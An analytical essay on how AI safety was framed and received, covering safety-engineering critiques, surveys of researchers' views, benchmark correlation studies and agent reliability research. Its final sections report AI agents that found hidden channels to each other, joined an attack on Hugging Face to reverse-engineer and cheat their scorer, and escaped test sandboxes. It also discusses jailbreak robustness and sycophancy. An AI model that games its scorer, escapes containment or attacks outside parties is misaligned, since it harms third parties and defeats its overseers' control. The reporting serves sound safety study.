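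The example for scalable oversight was an IBM Watson system for advising on cancer treatment, on which a Houston hospital spent 62 million dollars over five years. Because privacy law kept patients' records out of reach, the system learned from guidelines and published studies instead, and doctors never trusted it enough to use it on patients. The project wasted money but caused no accident. In Leveson's terms, a tool that nobody uses on patients may be unreliable without being unsafe.

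Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers should study mistakes in building and maintaining systems as well as flaws in their theoretical design, and should check their lists of problems against real cases. They also wanted the people affected by a system to help set its safety requirements. Their cases show that a list organised around a designer's intentions can leave out the part played by the designer's employer, though a handful of selected cases can't show how often accidents have organisational causes.

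### "Alignment", "capabilities" and military standards

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, think the newer vocabulary is causing harm in defence. Alignment research studies what a system is trying to do, and capability tests measure what a model could do, whoever uses it. Neither covers what could go wrong when a particular army uses a particular system for a particular job. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a specific design against specific requirements and have no test for a "generic" vehicle.

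They object most strongly to the way AI companies use the term "safety case". In other industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The limit on risk is set first, and the safety case then has to show that the system stays within it. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind's framework reverses this order by using a safety case to set the target. They also criticise companies for promising that a model won't cause a catastrophe without defining "catastrophe" or giving an acceptable probability.

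Safety engineers argue that a military official who sees familiar terms may assume the usual safety work has been done and approve a system that falls short of military standards. Because civilian industries sometimes borrow those standards, the weaker requirements could spread to power stations or policing. The engineers also fear that talk of alignment makes "safety" sound unrelated to dependable machinery, and so easier for politicians to dismiss.

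Khlaaf and Myers West give strong evidence for the difference in vocabulary but weaker evidence for its consequences, because they don't trace a particular military approval to a misunderstood safety case. Commanders in a hurry might have bought the same systems whatever the companies called their tests. Khlaaf and Myers West also draw too sharp a line between alignment and hazards. They accept that a system's purpose can itself be hazardous, and a cleaning robot that throws away people's papers because of a badly chosen score is both an alignment problem and a hazard.

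### Systems without a fixed use

The engineers' point about context also applies to misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who described AI as normal technology, have argued that safety isn't a property of a model. A language model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the user will send it to customers or use it to steal passwords, so most of the protection has to come from elsewhere, such as the filters that check incoming email.

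The usual reply is that general-purpose models have no fixed context. Fearnley and Habli explain that the older methods were developed for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. The designers of a nuclear plant knew what it was for, but a company that releases a language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write birthday cards or to run a warehouse. A fault in the model may also appear in thousands of products at once, and if every customer analysed only its own product, perhaps nobody would look for the shared fault.

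Testing a model by itself can therefore be useful, just as it is useful to test an engine before installing it in an aircraft. But the engine test doesn't show that the aircraft is safe. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that systematic safety thinking can improve capability tests.

Engineers also don't need to foresee every use. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on safety in complex systems, accepts that people usually can't predict every way an accident might happen, but argues that analysing hazards can prevent whole classes of accident. The most effective measures remove a hazard. For example, a robot with no access to the building's locks can't let in a burglar, even if its objective is bad, a sensor is faulty or someone attacks it.

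The two traditions have mixed most in safety cases. The British nuclear industry began using these more than 60 years ago, mainly to address physical harm. By 2025, Fearnley and Habli could cite some that covered ethical problems and others that covered catastrophic risks from general-purpose models. David Krueger co-wrote one of the proposals for safety cases for advanced AI.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to schedule its operations. The agent's safety case would include elements from safety engineering, such as a list of hazards (a delayed emergency operation, for instance), a risk limit set by someone other than the developer, and a way for staff to take over if the agent stops. It would also include methods from AI safety research, such as tests of whether the agent behaves differently when it appears to be unsupervised, and attempts to trick it into moving a patient down the schedule.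 Reviewers would then look for reasons to doubt each claim. If the tests took place only in the developer's laboratory, they would ask whether the results hold in a crowded hospital at night.

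## Did the new wording change what researchers thought?

Some people who presented AI safety as robustness and reliability hoped to bring ordinary machine learning researchers into the subject. By 2017 there were encouraging signs. The 2016 NeurIPS workshop on reliable machine learning had attracted 29 papers. In the Future of Life Institute's report on the 2017 conference, Krakovna wrote that she had a general sense that "near-term AI safety is now mainstream" and that long-term safety was slowly becoming mainstream too.

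Krakovna's evidence about near-term safety was a keynote on fairness, some workshops on security, and a debate about whether interpretable models are needed. These subjects had their own audiences, so their success doesn't show that people had come to share Russell's worry. For long-term safety, she pointed to several talks in the main programme and to the "Aligned AI" workshop. She worked on long-term safety, so she was well placed to notice such talks but may also have been quick to find them encouraging. Two years later, papers on long-term safety were still a small minority at the workshop she helped organise.

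A subject can also become respectable without anyone changing their mind. Researchers who always thought the worry was reasonable may stop being embarrassed to say so, or students who already share it may join the field. To tell these changes apart from persuasion, somebody has to ask researchers what they think, not just count workshop papers.

### Eight introductions to AI safety

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study of which introductions to AI safety appeal to machine learning researchers. They chose authors at random from three big conferences of 2021, and about 28 of them went through eight texts and talks in a set order. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. From most to least popular, the eight were:

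1. Jacob Steinhardt's blog posts on how AI changes as systems get bigger.
2. Gates's own talk about interviews with AI researchers.
3. Sam Bowman's essay urging language researchers to engage with AI safety.
4. John Schulman's answers to common arguments about alignment.
5. Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine".
6. Paul Christiano's talk on current alignment research.
7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning.
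8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from AI that seeks power.

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material by and for people in their field. In their comments, the researchers asked for experimental evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on existential risk or fear.

Readers soon questioned this apparent support for the reframing, objecting that the researchers had preferred the texts that said least about extinction. Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. An article on an unrelated subject could have scored highest on these three ratings. One critic guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn the basic arguments for catastrophic risk. Gates and Burns hadn't asked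 how much each item changed anyone's views.

Gates's talk came second even though it is about alignment and existential risk throughout, so it doesn't fit the objection well. It reports what other machine learning researchers think, which may have made it seem less speculative. The participants also knew that Gates was running the study and hadn't yet paid them, but Gates doubted that this mattered much because they seemed happy to criticise.

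Another possibility is that researchers were rating the authors. One person suggested repeating the study with the names swapped, and Gates agreed that status was probably important. Status can't explain the whole order, though, since Russell, who co-wrote the field's best-known textbook, came fifth.

The sample is also too small to support a precise ranking. If ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a reasonable guess for a 7-point scale, the average from 28 people has a standard error of 1.5/√28, or 0.28, and a 95 per cent margin of about 0.56 points either way. The same people rated everything, which helps a little when comparing two items. The margin for the difference between two averages is 0.79 if people's ratings of the two items are unrelated, and 0.56 if they have a correlation of 0.5. So the study is better evidence about the top and bottom of the list than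 about the order in the middle.

One defence of mild texts is that they persuade slowly: a researcher who starts thinking about related problems may be more receptive to the argument about extinction a few months later. Another participant in the discussion found this alarming and wanted people to choose arguments because they were true, not because they were convincing. A single round of ratings can't show whether mild texts do persuade slowly.

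### Putting the worry to researchers directly

Gates had already tried a more direct approach, interviewing 97 researchers in February and March 2022, 92 of them chosen from submissions to two of the same conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. Gates presented both problems as dangerous and didn't describe either as a matter of robustness or reliability.

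The researchers were split on both arguments. But when Gates followed up five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for one conversation, and it counts against the idea that researchers will listen only to a softened version.

But there was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" could include becoming more confident that the worry is mistaken. People may also be kinder to someone who has listened to them for an hour than to an essay. Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds during the interview, and 24 said yes, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds.

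The interviews also give the reframing some support. Some researchers who didn't want to work on alignment said they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Those who might be interested often wanted a specific question to work on. "Concrete Problems" had tried to provide both. More researchers had also heard of AI safety, the broader term, than of AI alignment (76 per cent against 41 per cent).

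### The surveys from 2016 to 2024

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. For the first round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Google announced "Concrete Problems" about a week before the survey closed, so this round shows roughly what researchers thought before that paper could have influenced them. That spring, Etzioni had asked the AAAI's fellows only about dates, but Grace and colleagues also asked about priorities.

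Survey respondents were asked how much society should "prioritize AI safety research, relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The survey defined this as research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI rather than improving what it can do. Examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification, policy research and work on "long-term existential risks from AI systems". In 2016, 48 per cent of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority and 12 per cent wanted less.

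Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked a similar question in the autumn of 2019 but defined safety differently, as work to make AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and more likely to do what their operators intend. This definition is close to the presentation of safety as robustness and reliability, and 68 per cent of the 524 respondents wanted such work to have more priority.

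AI Impacts ran further rounds in 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the results of the last in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 72 per cent now wanted more or much more safety research. It also gives the year by which respondents in each round saw a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

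| Year of survey | Survey | Respondents | Want more priority for safety research | 50 per cent chance of machines outdoing people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 | 48% | 2061 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 68% | – |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | just under 70% | 2059 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | AI Impacts | 1,580 | 72% | 2042 |

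Almost all of the rise in support for safety research had happened by the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out after that survey, in November 2022, and the best-known public warnings followed in 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents moved their 50 per cent date 12 years earlier, but the share who wanted more safety research barely changed.

The 2019 result suggests that most of the rise came even earlier, before GPT-3. That would fit the reframing, since the rise would fall in the three years after "Concrete Problems". But Zhang and colleagues warned that their new definition might explain the difference from 2016. If the milder definition added 10 points, the comparable figure for 2019 would be 58 per cent, and about half of the rise would have come between 2019 and 2022, when researchers were also getting used to GPT-3. The definition can't explain the whole rise, because AI Impacts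 went back to its original definition in 2022 and still got almost 70 per cent.

In a small wording experiment in the 2023 round, some respondents got the old definition and others got one that added research on bias in AI models to the list of examples. The two groups, 1,329 people in all, differed in their answers by only 0.03 standard deviations. With that many people, a difference of more than about 0.15 would be surprising. So mentioning bias didn't make safety more or less attractive to these researchers. However, adding one example is a much smaller change than using a new name.

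Respondents also rated the priority of safety research relative to its level at the time, and the field grew a great deal over these years, so a steady 70 per cent might mean that researchers wanted more and more of it. DailyAI quotes AI Impacts as saying in January 2024 that the share answering "much more" was "way up since 2016".

### Who answered

The response rate fell from 21 per cent in 2016 to about 10 per cent in 2024, and people who care about safety may have become more likely to reply than others. If the 2016 figure was accurate, this could explain the whole rise in support for more safety research, from 48 to 72 per cent, only if supporters were 2.8 times as likely to reply in 2024 as everyone else. Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of bias in 2016 by leaving the subject out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with a sample of people who hadn't replied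 and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country.

A bigger problem in telling whether researchers changed their minds is that the surveys mostly contacted different people. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in 2024. Even if all 1,634 people from the 2016 list were among them, they would make up only 8 per cent. The average could have risen without anyone changing their mind if the newcomers already held different views. Zhang and colleagues did go back to some of the 2016 respondents, which is the right way to detect persuasion, but their main comparison is between the two whole groups.

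Portfolio also reports that the 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on.

### Estimates of extinction

Support for safety research rose by more than 20 points, but the typical estimate of how likely the worst outcome was didn't change for years. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that machines better than people at every task would have an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" effect in the long run. The median was 5 per cent again in 2022 and 2023, and the average fell from 14 to 9 per cent between those two rounds.

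The reframing may therefore have changed researchers' priorities without changing their beliefs about extinction, roughly as one would expect if they came to accept "safety" in its wider sense. But the median estimate was 5 per cent in 2016, so many researchers already thought the danger worth taking seriously. Part of the reframing's effect may have been to make them less reluctant to discuss it in public, which a confidential survey can't measure.

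A related question was about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, but the average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The median had only just reached 10 per cent, since 51 per cent of respondents across three versions of the question gave at least a 10 per cent chance.

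The different versions of that question also tested the effect of wording. In 2023, some researchers estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or disempowerment, while others estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would do so. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the average estimate was 16.2 per cent for the first version and 19.4 per cent for the second, a gap that would seldom arise by chance with almost 2,000 respondents. The 2022 round had a gap in the same direction. Researchers gave higher estimates when the question spelled out the loss of control, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that blunt wording makes them dismiss the danger.

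Estimates of AI's risks and timelines depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 study of college graduates, Karger and colleagues changed the format of a question about existential risk from AI, partly by giving examples of other unlikely events, and the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but their answers also varied with the question. When AI Impacts asked them in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, they gave a date 56 years later.

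### What researchers worry about most

Researchers could agree that safety deserved more attention without making loss of control one of their main concerns. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 problems carefully. Compared with the American public, researchers in 2019 gave slightly more importance to two engineering problems, safe self-driving cars and failures of critical AI systems, and significantly less to "value alignment", defined as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values.

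O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers into categories. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and 4 per cent alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

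O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts' questions make its findings less valuable, because asking researchers to put a probability on extinction treats them as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of describing a risk. Grace had already complained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrated her survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

Both results could be right. A researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still name fraud as her greatest worry, perhaps because fraud is certain and she sees it every week. A question that asks for a single worry also doesn't record anyone's second choice. AI Impacts' own respondents ranked loss of control well down the list when they could compare it with other dangers. In 2024, 83 per cent thought there should be substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, compared with 46 per cent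 for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

Researchers can also think a problem is important without wanting to leave their current work for it. The 2023 round summarised Russell's argument from "Of Myths and Moonshine", including his line about getting exactly what you ask for. Of the respondents, 54 per cent thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought the problem was harder than others in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

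Severin Field found a similar mixture in a much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied. Of these, 77 or 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. And 42 per cent said artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about.

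Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. He writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but his detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Either way, most of these researchers hadn't studied one of the central arguments for the worry that Russell described in 2014.

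Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think the risks were overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who dismiss the subject have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

Field tested whether reading would change participants' minds by randomly assigning each of them one of four texts. One was an excerpt from Russell's essay, two were more dramatic warnings about technology, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor existential risk. None had a clear effect, though people found Russell's the most convincing. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a simple comparison would reliably detect only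 differences of at least about one point on Field's 5-point scale, which is more than a five-minute reading is likely to produce.

### Other explanations for the change

Apart from the reframing, the most obvious explanation for researchers' changing views is that AI systems got better. Gates's interviewees who accepted the arguments that AI could be dangerous were quite likely to believe that advanced AI would arrive. Those who thought it would never arrive most often said they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it. Seeing GPT-3 and ChatGPT could have removed that doubt without any change in wording. The dates by which people in AI Impacts' surveys expected advanced AI fit this explanation well, since they hardly changed between 2016 and 2022 and then moved much earlier after ChatGPT. The rise in support for safety research fits less well, because most of it came before ChatGPT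 and perhaps before GPT-3.

Famous researchers may also have changed people's minds. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the hundreds of signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also lists Ilya Sutskever as a signatory and describes him, Hinton and Bengio as the three most cited AI researchers in history.

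The 2023 statement was strongly worded. Hinton and Bengio, who signed it, had also signed the "robust and beneficial" letter in 2015. The reframing in that letter may have prepared them for the later statement, but the eight years of rapid progress in AI between the two documents could also explain why they signed. In an interview for his 2024 Nobel Prize, Hinton expressed the worry in its original form, as losing control over beings more intelligent than humans.

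Agreement with a statement can depend as much on the audience as on the wording. Pollsters asked two groups about the same sentence from the Center for AI Safety. About 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it in July 2023, and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The wording can't explain the difference, though the dates may explain part of it.

Money can make a field grow whether or not established researchers change their minds. Students who can get training, a salary and readers outside the universities don't need to persuade a sceptical professor first. Transformer reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three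 years.

Transformer also quotes Krueger as saying that, until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. She says the subject is now extremely popular with students. If Krueger and Saphra are right, the workshops of 2016 and 2017 made robustness and reliability easier to discuss, but most academics continued to dismiss alignment for several more years.

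These causes are hard to separate because they reinforced each other. For example, Musk's money supported Christiano's work on "Concrete Problems". The paper gave students problems to work on, and some of those students later joined companies whose products made people take AI more seriously.

The effect of the new wording would be even harder to isolate in a new survey, because in September 2026 several prominent researchers backed a former Anthropic employee's warning about human extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra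 celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, that figure has a margin of error of more than 9 points, so it might be no higher than the 34 per cent who preferred slower progress in AI Impacts' 2024 round. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that respondents still most often chose malicious use by people as the main danger of the next decade, at 37.9 per cent.

### The same text under different labels

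An experiment could separate the effect of the words from these other causes. Researchers would all read the same short description of a technical problem, such as an agent that finds flaws in its reward model, with no author's name attached. The heading, assigned at random, would call the problem either "AI safety" or "machine learning reliability". Everyone would then rate the problem's importance from 1 to 7. Both groups would have seen the release of ChatGPT and heard the same warnings, so a difference between their average ratings would come from the label or from chance.

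The groups would need to be much larger than in the studies so far. Suppose again that the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and that a difference of 0.3 points is the smallest worth knowing about. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5/0.3)² ≈ 390.

Testing two labels would therefore take about 780 people. Adding "value alignment" and "existential safety" would bring the total to about 1,560, close to the number AI Impacts analysed in 2024. At a 10 per cent response rate, reaching that total would mean inviting more than 15,000 researchers.

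The same experiment could test the main objection to Gates and Burns's pilot, which is that researchers liked the mild texts because of what they left out. Half of each group would read an extra paragraph explaining how the problem could lead to a loss of control. With two labels, the same 780 people would be enough to measure the average effects of the label and the paragraph. Testing whether a mild label makes the paragraph more acceptable would need more people, about 780 in each of the four combinations to detect an effect of 0.3 points.

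Ratings given right after reading may not last, so the experimenters should ask again after six months, as Gates did. A researcher can also call a problem important out of politeness, so the experimenters could offer everyone a list of related papers and count how many people open one.

Such an experiment would measure how the labels affect people today, who already have opinions about them. Nobody ran one in 2016, when many researchers were encountering the term "AI safety" for the first time.

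## Does robustness research address the original worry?

A researcher who likes the phrase "machine learning reliability" may still do work that does not make superintelligence any less dangerous. So whether the reframing succeeded depends on the research people do as well as on their attitudes.

If work on robustness, calibration and reliability also addresses the original worry, systems that improve on those measures should get better at staying within the limits people set. Their remaining failures should look like malfunctions, erratic and more common in unfamiliar conditions. If the work left out the question of goals, systems should improve on the same measures but still cross limits when that helps with the task. Goodfellow's argument is also compatible with a middle position, that robustness is necessary but not enough. In that case, we would expect agents to look for flaws in whatever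 scores them. Companies might also have got more robust models without this research, by making them more capable, in which case it added little.

### What safety papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that work on present dangers is hard to separate from work on future ones. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including "Concrete Problems". They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't cite a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow field. That left 383 papers, about one in seven.

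They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group, "noise and outliers", included work on classifiers that learn from partly wrong labels. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", covered work on systems that rewrite themselves, tamper with their own reward or resist correction, as well as the few papers on existential risk itself.

This supports the complaint about dilution less than it seems to, because the headings are a poor guide to the contents. Research on agents whose goals don't match human preferences comes under "lack of control enforcement", the fourth largest group. The two highly cited papers that represent "system misspecification" are about making a model forget some of its training data and about retraining models quickly, although the heading sounds as if it refers to Russell's genie.

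Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that dividing AI safety into near-term and long-term problems is too simple, because work on both shares vocabulary and techniques. Both kinds of work discuss adversarial robustness and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off). They see the whole field as a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology, and add that existential risk still deserves study.

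Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows that the two kinds of research overlap in methods. It counts topics and doesn't measure whether any danger fell, so it can't show that solving one problem solves the other. The search was also likely to make robustness prominent, because "robust" is a common word in machine learning and was one of only three safety terms. They acknowledge that the databases leave out most preprints and all the online forums where people discuss alignment.

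### Which safety scores rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether robustness and other safety properties improve by themselves as models become more capable. "Safetywashing" is the paper's word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Its co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, who led "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety".

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more because of its units. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. If *z*ⱼ is a model's rescaled score on test *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test, its capability score is

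*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

This one number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models. A large Mistral model scored 4.85, and a very small Alibaba model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety test, scored so that higher meant safer. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test, the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80 per cent. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so a safety test with a figure that high is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 per cent as low.

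| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| How much judges like a chatbot's answers (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| A fixed set of deliberately tricky text questions (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| A fixed set of photographs that fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Resisting altered images calculated to fool the classifier (PGD) | −41.8% |
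| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Resisting jailbreaks found by an optimisation algorithm (GCG) | −28.4% |
| Calibration, measured by Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration, measured by root-mean-square error | 20.1% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user (sycophancy test) | −66.8% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. For the two image tests, capability means accuracy on ordinary photographs.

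As models improved, they did better on fixed collections of hard examples that had fooled older models, but they remained vulnerable to jailbreaks and to attacks that use a model's own gradients. Research on adversarial robustness in Goodfellow's tradition, where something actively searches for a model's mistakes, was therefore working on a problem that greater capability hadn't solved.

The result for calibration depends on the measure. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score equals the squared calibration error plus a second term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. The robot that labelled 600 objects with 95 per cent confidence and 85 per cent accuracy, and 400 with 70 per cent confidence and 65 per cent accuracy, has a calibration term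 of 0.007 and a second term of 0.1675, so its Brier score is about 0.17. A new robot that is right 99 per cent of the time but always reports 89 per cent confidence would have a worse calibration term, 0.01, but a Brier score of only 0.02. A company could use these Brier scores to advertise the new robot as far better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, and they quote Russell's passage about the genie in a list of "dubious intuitive arguments". But their alignment tests measure how highly people or other models rate a chatbot's answers, so their conclusion applies mainly to those tests. The sycophancy result is closer to Russell's worry, since a model that tells users what they want to hear may please them without helping them. Sycophancy was worse in more capable models.

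A high correlation suggests only that the property will probably improve without special effort. The property may still be important, and a low correlation doesn't show that a safety test is good. Ren and colleagues measured models from early 2024 and recommended repeating the measurements as training methods change.

### Calibration, consistency and jailbreaks in 2026

Part of this has changed with newer models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model, running as an agent, attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, rearranged the data, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

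Their measure of consistency distinguishes between agents with the same success rate. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the other has a success rate of 80 per cent and a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five on every task has the same success rate, but its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An owner can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but can't predict when the second will fail.

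Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. Most agents coped with failed tools and rearranged data, but many still had trouble when someone rephrased the request.

Calibration improved noticeably, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies deliberately trained for it. That fits the earlier finding that greater capability doesn't automatically bring better calibration. But on the research tasks, agents became no better at telling their successes from their failures. The summary score for "predictability" is a Brier score, which partly measures accuracy, so some of its rise may reflect higher accuracy, although the separate calibration measure improved too.

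In the newest claim about adversarial robustness, OpenAI says that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and outside ones it arranged. If so, deliberate work has improved a property that didn't improve with capability alone in 2024. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The two results come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other. They suggest that a model can get better at resisting users who want it to misbehave and worse at staying within its authority.

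Rabanser and colleagues exclude value alignment from their study and use "safety" only for how often and how badly an agent breaks operating rules. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper, see AI as normal technology, so people who disagree about superintelligence can evidently agree that reliability doesn't guarantee good goals.

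The most capable recent models broke the fewest customer-service rules in this study, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. These results are encouraging about everyday mistakes, but the safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks rules by the severity of the violations, so breaking a minor rule (severity 0.25) in 4 per cent of tasks counts the same as a disaster (severity 1) in 1 per cent. For that reason, Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also describes agent failures as mostly benign but occasionally catastrophic. It adds that people must be able to govern systems that act on the world and recover from those systems' mistakes.

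### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine what the agents had done and written. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

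Many of the agents involved had received impossible tasks by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass anyway. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

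Goodfellow predicted in 2017 that an agent would search for errors in whatever rewards it, and here agents did so together for days. He proposed making the scorer more robust, but these agents already believed theirs was hard to fool. Within hours they had a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR understands that OpenAI had set up no such check. Because the agents expected one, they looked for more elaborate ways around it, and the attack grew out of that search. Still, if the scorer had never rewarded cheating during training, the agents might have been less inclined to try it.

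Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also had agents get out of their restricted test environments. It adds that the AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cybersecurity tests.

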